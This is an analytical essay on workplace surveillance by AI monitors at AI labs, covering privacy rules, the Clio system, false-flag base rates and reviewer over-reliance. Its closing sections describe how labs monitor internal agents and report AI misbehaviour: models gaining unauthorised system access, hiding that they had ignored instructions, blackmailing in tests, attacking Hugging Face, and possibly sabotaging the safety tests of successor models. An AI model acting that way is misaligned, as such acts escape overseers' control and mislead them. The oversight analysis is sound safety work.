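Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made the best-known case for machine reading in a 2005 Washington Post article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He defended Pentagon intelligence programmes, including a data-mining project, against the charge that they threatened civil liberties. Computers first searched the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value. Posner argued that this protected privacy because it kept most of the data away from human readers, and a computer "is not a sentient being". The privacy blog TeachPrivacy called his argument "quite startling and troublesome".

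His point about sifting is good. A security officer looking for stolen code in the engineer's email would also learn about the cancer treatment, whereas software could clear the email without any colleague finding out. Most employees would probably prefer the software. But this justifies only the sifting, not what the organisation later does with the messages it has stored.

The Defense Department used to define collection similarly. Under a Defense Intelligence Agency handbook described by The Intercept (2014), information was "collected" only once an employee had received it for use and taken some step to use or keep it. In 2013, James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, compared the NSA's database to a library and said that collecting Americans' data would mean "taking the book off the shelf and opening it up". EFF, a digital rights group, replied that a book joins a library's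 collection when the library adds it.

The department dropped this definition in 2016. According to the Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2016), information now counts as collected when the department's intelligence agencies receive it, so the privacy rules apply immediately. Under the old wording, agencies could keep information about Americans indefinitely as long as nobody analysed it, according to C4ISRNET's *4 major changes coming to DoD intel policy* (2016). Agencies now have deadlines, but if the target was abroad, they may take up to 25 years to decide whether to keep incidentally collected information permanently.

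Under the old definition, a lab could store everything its staff wrote for years and tell them it had collected nothing. Counting every capture as collection avoids this.

Tokson, in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, accepts much of Posner's premise but uses it to argue for more protection from the government. US courts have held that people lose their Fourth Amendment interest in information they voluntarily give to a third party. Internet users give their service providers almost everything they write, so this rule could leave their emails unprotected. Tokson answers that usually only automated equipment handles the emails, so users have not exposed them to anyone and the police cannot treat their privacy as already lost.

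The same reasoning would limit a lab. If a software scan doesn't count as reading, a manager can't justify opening a message by saying the company has already read it.

### What machine reading changes

Software can read everything. Tokson notes that the FBI recorded up to half a million conversations between 1941 and the mid-1960s, while targeting at least 13,500 people and organisations. The monitor at the imaginary lab of 2,000 people would read 600,000 items in a single day. Most would be much shorter than a phone call, but the monitor would cover almost everyone at the lab.

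The software can also extract much more from messages than the software Posner described. A search for names and phone numbers won't reveal that an engineer is unhappy, but a language model could infer it from forty messages that each seem trivial. If no colleague has read all forty, the inference can expose something that no single reader knew.

Monitoring can also harm an employee when no person reads the messages. Suppose the monitor mistakes an engineer's draft complaint to a regulator for a leak and locks the engineer's account. The engineer can't work and may miss a deadline for filing the complaint, even though nobody has read it.

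Monitoring may also have a chilling effect, where people avoid saying or doing lawful things because they fear the consequences. This depends on what people expect, so it can occur even if nobody reads their messages. Tokson's evidence, including a survey of internet users, suggests that people distinguish sharply between exposure to humans and exposure to automated systems, which is a reason to expect less of a chilling effect from software.

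But email software is a weak comparison for workplace monitoring, because it mostly delivers messages, while an AI monitor exists to alert someone who could get the employee fired. An employee who jokes about selling the model weights can't see whether the monitor ignored the joke or sent it to security. Employees may therefore behave as if a person reads everything, at least until they have good reason to trust the limits on the monitor.

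The size of this effect inside an AI lab is uncertain. A lab could get some evidence by counting the safety concerns staff raise in writing before and after it introduces a monitor, and by asking them in an anonymous survey what they no longer write down.

### How language models could weaken the existing rules

Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) argues that if intelligence agencies used language models on the messages they already hold, the models could undermine the rules on retention, masking and searches, even if the wording of those rules stayed the same.

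Staff have had limited time to find reasons for keeping messages beyond the usual five years. A model could write thousands of plausible justifications, and a senior official who had to sign them all would be unlikely to check each one carefully. Analysts might also mark more messages as potentially useful, hoping a model would later find connections they had missed.

A model could undo masking by combining reports. Suppose that in one report "a U.S. person" tells the missile buyer about an export licence, and in another a U.S. person in Ohio sells high-pressure valves. A model that reads both might work out that the person is Laura. The analyst would not have requested her name, so there might be no record that anyone had unmasked her.

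An analyst could get round the search rules by asking a model who is organising a protest, instead of entering an American's name. The model matches on meaning, so it could name a person whose messages never use the word "protest". It could also write and refine its own search terms.

The argument about searches is the most convincing of the three, because the FBI's filter tools have already let staff reach an American's messages without a logged search. The other two are more speculative. Whether a model can unmask someone depends on how much detail the reports contain, and an agency could reject justifications written by a model. Any FISA court analysis of how AI fits into Section 702 surveillance is still classified, so the public can't tell to what extent these problems have already arisen.

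Just Security's greatest concern is surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which permits bulk collection abroad without a specific target. The executive branch writes and supervises the rules for this surveillance, and no court oversees the collection. A lab that wrote and enforced its own monitoring rules would be in a similar position.

A lab could close part of the gap by treating a question to a model as a search for an employee whenever the answer singles that employee out, even if the question named nobody. This rule would cover OpenAI's reported leak searches. Software also makes it easy to record every question and answer for an auditor, but the lab would then have to protect those records too.

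### Reporting less than the software reads

Software can also give people much less information than they would get by reading the messages. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for systems that enforce decisions about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without a guard opening it and seeing everything inside.

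They call the guard's difficulty the bundling problem, because people often can't get one fact without getting others with it. For example, someone who shows a driving licence to prove their age also reveals everything else on the card.

An AI monitor could separate the relevant parts of the engineer's email from the private ones. If the attached file contains holiday photographs, the monitor could delete its copy at once and add one to a count of messages checked. If the file contains training code, the monitor could report the file name, the time and the outside address, and leave out the note about cancer. The human reviewer could see a code number instead of the engineer's name until a second person confirms that the file is confidential. The lab's executives might receive only monthly totals.

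These protections have limits. A verdict is hard to check without evidence, so the human reviewer needs at least a short extract. Trask and colleagues note that privacy is in tension with verification. Once the reviewer has seen the extract, the lab can't make them forget it, a version of what Trask and colleagues call the copy problem.

Their third difficulty is recursive oversight. If a lab appoints someone to check on its human reviewers, that person also gets access to private messages and could misuse them. Cryptography might solve this by letting an outside auditor test whether a system followed its rules without seeing the underlying data. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies this idea to AI governance, where it could let small organisations audit information they can't access themselves.

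Some of these methods take a lot of computation. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, did so even for fairly simple tasks when Trask and colleagues wrote. A lab could get part of the benefit with less computation by letting an auditor send invented messages through the monitor and compare its reports with the written rules.

Structured transparency also can't make a bad question acceptable. Trask and colleagues warn that someone could use these tools to analyse people's data while keeping it perfectly encrypted, then use the results to manipulate those people. A monitor that output only "yes" or "no" would reveal very little, but it could still do great harm if the question was whether an engineer had contacted a regulator.

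### Clio, a system that reports only patterns

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is a working example of software reading messages in place of people. It was built to study how customers use Claude, not to monitor employees. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A small model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. The software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see the descriptions and totals but not the conversations.

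This is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, the imaginary lab could process a day's 600,000 items for about $300.

In a test of the privacy protections on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. An AI system made these ratings, though it was right 98% of the time on a separate test set.

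Clio's privacy standard would be too loose for a workplace. Its scale accepts a description that might narrow someone's identity to a few thousand people. That offers some protection to users of a popular chatbot, but the imaginary lab has only 2,000 employees, so a detail that fits several thousand members of the public might fit only one employee.

#### Can an attacker get the private facts back?

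In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. Their attacker could add chats to the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when confident. Fewer chats were vulnerable when Clio analysed more chats at once.

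According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), its protections have also been tested by specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from data it was about to publish. They failed, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers an attack with planted chats possible but impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know when to plant them or what the researchers were asking, and most of the planted chats would probably never enter the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers who now design studies, or people they know, could know the timing and the questions.

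Anthropic's reasons are fairly good for a public chatbot with a huge number of users, but they would be much weaker inside a lab. An employee knows personal details about colleagues, can send many messages and can assume that the monitor reads all of them. A lab that shared detailed patterns with its whole staff could therefore expose people even if it never named them.

#### Why patterns won't catch a thief

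Clio is good at finding behaviour that many accounts share. It revealed a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. But Tamkin and colleagues say it can't find rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. One engineer stealing the model weights would be such an event.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for people who break its rules, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. Only a small number of authorised staff may see the results, which can be traced to individual accounts. A lab looking for insider threats would need something like this less private version. The version that reports only patterns would better suit questions such as how often staff work around an access restriction.

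Keeping people away from the original messages also makes errors harder to notice. Anthropic (2026) found that badly worded questions could put conversations into misleading categories, and that these mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. A lab will therefore need some human review, even if that reduces privacy somewhat.

### Where an AI system keeps what it reads

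Reading messages doesn't normally change a language model's weights, so once a session ends, the model itself has no memory of the engineer's diagnosis. A lab might truthfully tell its staff that the model forgets, even though the system around the model could still store the diagnosis in several places.

| Place | What might remain of the message about cancer treatment |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full message and the surrounding conversation, perhaps also on an outside provider's servers |
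| Logs | The model's answer and written reasoning, which may quote the message |
| Summaries and scores | A line such as "discussed medical leave", or a suspicion score with no explanation |
| Search indexes | A list of numbers representing the message's meaning, which lets a search for "illness" find it |
| Training data | The message as an example for improving the monitor, and anything a retrained model memorised |

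For each conversation, Clio can create several of these records: a summary, a list of 768 numbers that represents the summary's meaning and, in some safety work, a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. Summaries are less revealing than full conversations, but they can still contain private information. If 1.5% of the imaginary lab's summaries did, as in Anthropic's test, the monitor would create about 9,000 of them a day. The true rate for workplace messages could be much higher or lower.

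Summaries can also be unfair. Anthropic's staff checked 200 of Clio's summaries and judged 96% of them accurate. The main errors came in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. Anthropic also warns in an appendix that group descriptions can exaggerate, for instance by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a lab deleted a message but kept a summary that made it sound sinister, the employee could no longer prove the summary wrong. It would be fairer to delete both, or to keep both while the lab investigates.

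The claim that the model forgets is therefore true of the whole system only if the lab deletes all of these records, including backups. Each record needs a link to the original message so the software can find and delete them together. The lab should also test whether deletion works, since the FBI's automatic deletion failed without anyone noticing. It could send a harmless message containing an unusual phrase, wait until the deletion date and search every system for the phrase.

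Messages used as training data are the hardest to remove, because the lab may have to retrain the model without them. The simplest solution is to keep employees' messages out of training and use invented examples instead. This might make the monitor somewhat less accurate, because invented messages rarely capture all the odd ways people write.

### Which old limits does software replace?

Software can read a whole message and then delete it, so a lab has little reason to make its monitor spot-check messages the way police spot-check wiretapped calls. Human reviewers can't forget what they read, so they still need a rule about when to stop reading.

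A lab also has much less reason than an intelligence agency to keep unreviewed messages for years. Agencies keep them partly because nobody has had time to assess them, but an AI monitor can assess a message within seconds. The lab could delete the monitor's copy of a cleared message, and everything derived from it, the same day.

The monitor doesn't need an archive of its own. The best argument for one is that some messages look suspicious only later, as Alfozan's alleged questions about meeting rooms did, but the originals usually remain in the lab's ordinary email, chat or tool records. Investigators with a specific reason could get approval to search there.

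Limits on purpose matter more when software reads the messages. An officer would once have had to listen to thousands of calls to learn which employees criticised management, but a lab could now find out by adding one sentence to its monitor's instructions. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used a single yes-or-no question to pick out conversations about politics and voting, so that it could look for misuse. That purpose was reasonable, but the same method could pick out conversations about union organising or complaints about safety.

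Changing the monitor's instructions is in effect a new search of everyone at the company. A lab should therefore require someone outside the security team to approve each change, and should keep a record of the old and new wording. Otherwise a single engineer could redirect the monitoring of all 2,000 employees, even if the lab has strict rules for searching one employee's messages.

The limits on what happens after a flag also matter more, because software can act on thousands of people before anyone notices a mistake. Software could reasonably pause a suspicious file transfer for an hour, since the lab can easily undo the pause. Before a lab suspends someone or reports them to the police, a person should read the evidence. Human reviewers will therefore see some private messages however well the system works, and the number will depend heavily on how often the monitor is wrong.

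## How many innocent people would an AI monitor flag?

Nearly everyone an AI monitor flags is likely to be innocent, even if the monitor is quite accurate, because so few employees are malicious. Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate problem to computer security in 2000, but according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

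### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a lab has 4,000 staff, two of whom are malicious insiders. Its monitor flags 90% of malicious insiders over a year and 1% of innocent staff each month.

The monitor raises about 40 false flags a month on the 3,998 innocent employees, or 480 a year. It catches 1.8 insiders on average, so about one flag in 270 is correct. If the false flags were spread randomly, about 450 innocent employees, or 11% of the staff, would get at least one during the year.

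A monitor that reads everything must be very accurate to wrongly flag only 1% of employees a month. If each employee produces 300 items a day, or about 6,000 a month, it can wrongly flag only about one item in 600,000.

Suppose the lab adds a second automated check, which removes 95% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones. About 24 false flags and 1.6 true ones remain. This is a big improvement, but about 15 of every 16 flags still point to an innocent person. The second check also raises the chance of missing a given insider from 10% to 19%.

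### When both checks make the same mistakes

The lab would probably get the 95% figure by testing the second check on ordinary activity. Using it here assumes that the second check is no more likely to be wrong about messages the monitor got wrong than about any others. This is doubtful if both are language models, because if one mistakes a joke about selling the weights for a real plan, the other may well do the same.

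The table shows what happens if some false flags always fool both checks, while the second check still removes 95% of the rest.

| Checks | False flags a year | True flags a year | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 480 | 1.8 | 0.4% |
| Second check with independent errors | 24 | 1.6 | 6% |
| A quarter of false flags fool both | 138 | 1.6 | 1.2% |
| Half of false flags fool both | 252 | 1.6 | 0.6% |

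Language models share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges to pick the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten weaker judges supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure for its panel of nine. Spotting thieves is a different task, so the exact numbers won't apply to it.

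Using a second model from another company to check the monitor's flags may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found little difference among the leading models. Giving the second check different evidence may work better. For example, if the monitor reads the email, the second check could look only at whether the employee's project required the attached file. Either way, the lab should test the second check on the monitor's actual false flags, because those are the ones it has to remove.

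*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gave language models code to inspect, along with fabricated notes from another security tool. The models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances, and the false assurances lowered their detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. This suggests that a second check might be fairly good at dismissing false flags but easy to fool with a fabricated note that a manager had approved the transfer. When one model checked each claim separately, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points, though a second model gained less. A lab's second check could similarly look up whether the manager had approved the transfer. False flags on emails may be harder to dismiss than those on code, though, because an email rarely contains proof that its author is honest, and code often does contain proof that an alarm is false.

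### How accurate are existing detectors?

The best published evidence comes from Google, which has used a detector called Facade since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the detector can find attackers while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01% of users a day. In the 4,000-person lab, that would mean fewer than 100 false flags over 250 working days, about a fifth of the number in the example.

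Facade checks whether the documents, databases and internal websites people open fit their role, team and meetings. If several people with similar coworkers open similar files at around the same time, it treats the access as work-related. It doesn't need to read anyone's messages, so a lab may be able to catch some thieves with a system much less intrusive than one that reads everything.

These figures come from Google's own staff, who tested Facade on simulated attacks mixed with real employee activity. The false-alarm rate is more convincing than the detection rate, since real thieves may behave differently from the simulated attackers. Kantchelian and colleagues also accept that keeping false alarms so low means missing more attacks.

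#### The trouble with simulated data

Companies rarely publish their employees' logs, so academic researchers mostly use CERT, a dataset that simulates an organisation with scripted insider threats. On this data, *Insight-LLM* (2025) reports catching 95–97% of threats with a false-alarm rate just under 5%. If the 4,000-person lab had that false-alarm rate each month, it would wrongly flag someone about 2,300 times a year.

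*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes a system that looks for several kinds of evidence before raising an alarm. This cut false alarms on the CERT dataset from about 80 a day to six, a 92% reduction, which makes the 95% in the worked example look plausible. However, CERT is simulated, although the paper calls it a real dataset, and innocent behaviour may be unrealistically easy to recognise in a simulation.

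In *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), five security experts rated the realism of CERT's logs at an average of 1.78 out of 5. Many of CERT's emails are meaningless strings of words. *Chimera* uses AI agents to simulate more realistic companies, whose logs the experts rated 4.20. Four detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT but 0.69 to 0.82 on the new data. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are right. When the detectors were trained on CERT and tested on the new data, three of the four flagged everything as an attack.

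Flagging every record was right 30% of the time, so about 30% of the test records must have been attacks. In the worked example, only 0.05% of the staff are insiders. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how many of a lab's flags would be correct.

A model tested on logs it wrote may have an advantage because it recognises its own work. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the logs and then outperformed GPT-4o at finding the threats in them.

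#### Blaming the victim

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on 51 days of records from a simulated company. Most of the models flagged one of 48 innocent employees during a period before anyone had misbehaved. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 of the 48. Its final verdicts still got the same score as those of seven other models, so a lab that compared only those scores would miss the difference.

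The most worrying result concerns a simulated employee called Chris. A malicious colleague tricked him over the phone and then logged in to his account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models linked the call to the login, but eight treated Chris as a suspect. The other two detected that the login didn't match his usual devices and that his normal work had continued the same day.

Newer models would probably do better. But the test covers one small company, and its records contain fields that explicitly link some of the suspicious events. Real logs might not have such fields.

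### Detecting theft or predicting it

Nuclear facilities have similar reasons to worry about insiders. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (2025), written for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Baweja, Barr and Murphy reviewed how such facilities could use AI. They see some value in systems that flag unusual activity for people to investigate, but say that AI should never be used to predict who will become an insider threat, because such threats are too rare, the data too sparse and the mistakes too damaging.

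Even a very accurate classifier can fail when the event is rare. In the worked example, a monitor that never flagged anyone would classify 99.95% of the staff correctly but miss every real case.

INSA, a US intelligence industry group, takes a more permissive view. Its *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) agrees that people should make the final judgment, but suggests using AI to notice when employees become "disengaged", which it calls a frequent precursor to resignation or sabotage. Suppose 400 people in the 4,000-person lab are disengaged, including both insiders. Even software that identified disengagement perfectly would flag 398 innocent people, many of whom might just be unhappy with their managers. Baweja and colleagues have the better argument here. A monitor should look for acts, such as copying restricted files, rather than for an employee's mood.

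### Whose behaviour looks unusual?

An AI monitor would probably flag some innocent employees more often than others. Baweja and colleagues warn that monitoring systems may mistake cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour for signs of a threat. Little direct evidence shows how often this happens, but in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) found that a person's score depended partly on who they were.

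The detectors in that study scored each simulated working day by how badly they predicted its log. The log included what the employee did and facts about the employee, such as personality scores. The main detector ranked an insider's day of misconduct above one of the same person's normal days 68% of the time. When Angdembay scored only the behaviour, this rose to 85%. The profile still affected that score, because the detector predicted identical behaviour less well when it came with another employee's profile.

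Research on AI-text detectors offers a rough analogy for how a monitor might misjudge people because of their language. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which one detector labelled nearly 98% of English essays by Chinese students as AI-written, while detectors rarely misjudged native speakers. The company Turnitin replied that it found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most workplace messages are shorter than that, so the reply gives a lab little reassurance.

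The bias can also change direction. Some detectors use predictable writing as a sign of AI, and they often rate non-native English as predictable. But *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictably than native speakers on average. A lab therefore has to measure which group its monitor is biased against instead of assuming it knows.

Work patterns are probably a bigger source of error in a lab. Many detectors treat activity at unusual hours as suspicious. In Flynt's simulation, innocent employees log in during the morning and sometimes again around midday, so it doesn't test how a model would treat a parent who works after the children are asleep.

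When a monitor adds up many weak signs, a small difference between groups can greatly change how often their innocent members are flagged. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that checks 1,000 signs, each with a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. In a city of a million innocent people, it would flag about 226. If one group matched each sign 0.75% of the time, perhaps because its members often call relatives abroad at night, the same formula gives a false-flag rate about 45 times as high for that group.

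### Will human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Human reviewers can correct many false flags, but only if they are willing to disagree with the monitor. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they thought came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

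Other studies have found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that deference was weaker or absent when experts performed tasks from their own jobs. None of these studies involved insider threats. Security reviewers could defer to an AI more than doctors do, because clearing a real thief would embarrass them much more than investigating an innocent colleague.

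Explanations may not stop reviewers from accepting an AI's mistakes. In a study of 457 clinicians described in *From model failure to system harm*, a systematically biased AI made their diagnoses 11.3 percentage points less accurate, and showing them images that explained its advice gave no significant protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If a lab's reviewers must write a paragraph to dismiss a flag but can escalate it with one click, they will probably escalate too many.

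Reviewers who see 270 flags for every real insider may start dismissing them all. A second check would help, but it could also make reviewers too trusting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people defer more to automation that is consistently accurate. In the paper's own experiment, 236 US military cadets were less prone to this than the general public, possibly because of their training.

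A lab could have reviewers record their own verdict on an event before they see the monitor's. Liu and Gao note that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The lab could also mix in some events that the monitor did not flag. If reviewers found those almost as suspicious as the flagged ones, the lab would know that the reviewers were not separating threats from ordinary work.

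### What a flag can justify

"An alert is not evidence of misconduct", Angdembay writes. It is a reason to look briefly at the event that caused it. If each review takes 20 minutes, 480 flags a year require 160 hours, about a month's work for one person. That is little work for a 90% chance of catching each insider, so a monitor can still be useful if it raises many false flags. But with so many false flags, each one must do very little harm to the innocent person it flags.

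A flag alone should therefore not let a reviewer read the rest of someone's messages. Otherwise, the lab in the example would search the private correspondence of about 450 innocent people a year. Even after an independent second check, the chance of guilt would be only 6%. That is a weak basis for such a search, and police with so little evidence would struggle to show probable cause for a wiretap. The reviewer should search further only if the flagged event itself justifies it, for example because it contains restricted code in a file that nobody had permission to send.

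The lab should not suspend someone, tell their manager or call the police because of a flag alone. Repeated flags are not much better evidence if they have the same cause. For example, an engineer may trigger the monitor every month just by working at night.

The number of false flags is another reason to delete flags that reviewers have cleared. Without deletion, the lab would hold about 2,400 cleared flags after five years, and a search for an employee's name could return what looked like a long history of suspicion. The lab could still keep anonymous totals to measure its error rates, including totals for large groups such as night workers or staff on visas.

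## Should rules for watching AI agents differ from rules for watching people?

An AI lab has good reason to record everything its agents do, because agents have no private lives to protect and the lab may need complete records to work out what one of them did. But many agents work for people, and those agents' logs contain much of what the people write. A lab can examine an agent's behaviour under fairly loose rules, but when it uses the same log to examine a person, it should follow the rules that protect staff messages.

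### The case for recording everything

Agents are too numerous and too fast for people to watch them live. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. It also describes an OpenAI incident in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the agent. After an incident like that, a lab has to reconstruct what the agent did from records.

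Some misbehaviour is also so rare that a sample would probably miss it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions in order to get past a technical obstacle. In fewer than two of every million responses, the model was also dishonest about this or made it harder to notice. If a million responses included two such responses, a lab that kept a random 1% would have about a 2% chance of keeping at least one of them.

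US law gives agents no right to privacy that would weigh against complete records. Title III and FISA protect people and organisations, not software.

Complete records also let a lab investigate an agent in ways it can't investigate an employee. During tests in 2026, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. To find out why, the company is rerunning the models with targeted changes to their surroundings, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If one agent misbehaves, others running on the same model may well do the same, so the lab has good reason to search their logs too. It would have no such reason to read other engineers' messages if one engineer stole a file.

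### Adler's argument

Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, argues in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that companies should monitor how their own models behave internally even if they fully trust their employees. Companies use powerful unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests. Adler thinks an AI company is more like a biology lab working with new pathogens than a car manufacturer, which can test a faulty prototype on its own campus without endangering pedestrians elsewhere. A model that helps write the code meant to contain it might get out.

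He demands that companies at least log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs for signs of deception or other misbehaviour, and follow up on what they find. He expects companies will soon also need systems that can intervene while an agent is working.

Adler recognises that some companies may be reluctant to monitor everything, but thinks they could still take useful steps in the meantime. One likely reason for reluctance is that a monitor that has to approve each action slows the agent down. His minimum demand avoids this delay because the analysis happens after the agent has acted. Companies may also fear what complete logs would reveal in a lawsuit, and staff may not want anyone to read their prompts.

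Events in 2026 support his insistence on analysis. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of U.S. Rep. Casar complained that one of the incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its models did, only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic had the evidence all along but had generally checked only a sample of the transcripts after tests.

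Adler's broader claim, that internal AI use is largely unmonitored, is no longer true of Anthropic or OpenAI, but gaps remain. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

### What labs have published

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about how they monitor their internal agents after the fact. At both, an AI monitor reads the agents' transcripts and flags suspicious ones, and human reviewers examine some of those.

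By February 2026, Anthropic was automatically monitoring its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. In August it said it had extended the monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents. OpenAI says it monitors "most" of the settings in which it deploys such models, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues.

People see very little of this activity. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 a week, or roughly one in every one to two million of the total. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding runs for review. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a similar system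 at an unnamed lab, perhaps one of these two, where people review tens of cases a week.

More human review would make the lab safer but its staff's work less private. Reviewing 50 transcripts a week may not be enough to catch sabotage. Pistillo and colleagues point out that at that rate, reviewers would need years to clear 5,000 flags from an incident (about two, by simple division), though a company could presumably speed up in an emergency. But even 50 a week adds up to 2,600 a year, and a single transcript may cover hours of an engineer's work.

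A lab can ease this conflict by choosing carefully what people read. Reviewers could start with transcripts of automated tests, which often contain no employee's words. The lab can also test its monitor on invented transcripts of misbehaving agents, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. GovAI warns that the results are informative only if the invented attacks resemble real ones, and recommends that companies report how many of the invented attacks reach a human reviewer.

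#### How long labs keep the transcripts

It is less clear how long labs keep these records. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered an incident from January in its stored transcripts, so it must have kept some for at least six months. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. If Anthropic had deleted everything after 90 days, it would have lost the evidence from January.

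That is a good argument for keeping test records for a long time, but a weaker one for keeping records of agents that help staff with their daily work. Anthropic's search covered many automated tests and training exercises, which probably contain few private remarks. A lab could keep those test and training records for years and still delete an engineer's conversations with a coding agent much sooner, unless the monitor has flagged them.

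#### Outside readers

Independent evaluators may also read the logs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs give evaluators about as much access as employees who do similar work, and lists agent logs among the documents evaluators could examine. When evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, they had so much material that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

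Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to come across sensitive information, sometimes incidentally. They suggest that labs vet evaluators beforehand, supervise them and limit what they can take off site. These measures mainly protect the company's secrets. An employee whose prompts are in the logs would benefit more from a rule that evaluators see code numbers instead of names.

### Agents as insiders

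In 2025, Anthropic researchers described models that resorted to blackmail in tests as potential "insider threats". Pistillo and colleagues cite this research in their June 2026 memo and argue that government programmes against insider threats have not been updated to cover AI models. Most refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a department could monitor every employee with a security clearance and have no procedure for an AI model that leaks files those employees can access.

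The memo recommends testing each model under the conditions it will work in, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance what behaviour would end its access. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues later explained why AI labs are particularly exposed. An agent that helps develop its own successor could influence the successor's training or sabotage its safety tests, so the lab might build the same fault into a more capable model.

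The memo calls the risks from AI and human insiders "functionally indistinguishable". That is reasonable when a lab is deciding what to protect, because stolen weights are equally dangerous whoever took them. But the lab doesn't have to treat both suspects alike. An unreliable flag alone is too weak a reason to suspend an employee, but it could be enough to pause an agent for ten minutes, since the lab would lose only a little work.

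### The people in an agent's log

Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a customer's account keeps crashing. The agent reads the customer's records and a Slack thread about the fault, in which a colleague mentions that she will be away for surgery. The agent's log now contains the engineer's prompt, the customer's data and news of the colleague's surgery. The engineer chose to use the agent, but the customer and the colleague may not know it was involved.

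When a lab monitors an AI agent, the agent is in the position of the foreign target in surveillance law. The lab may watch the agent freely, but it also collects information about people whom the rules are supposed to protect. This is incidental collection, which can be common and expected.

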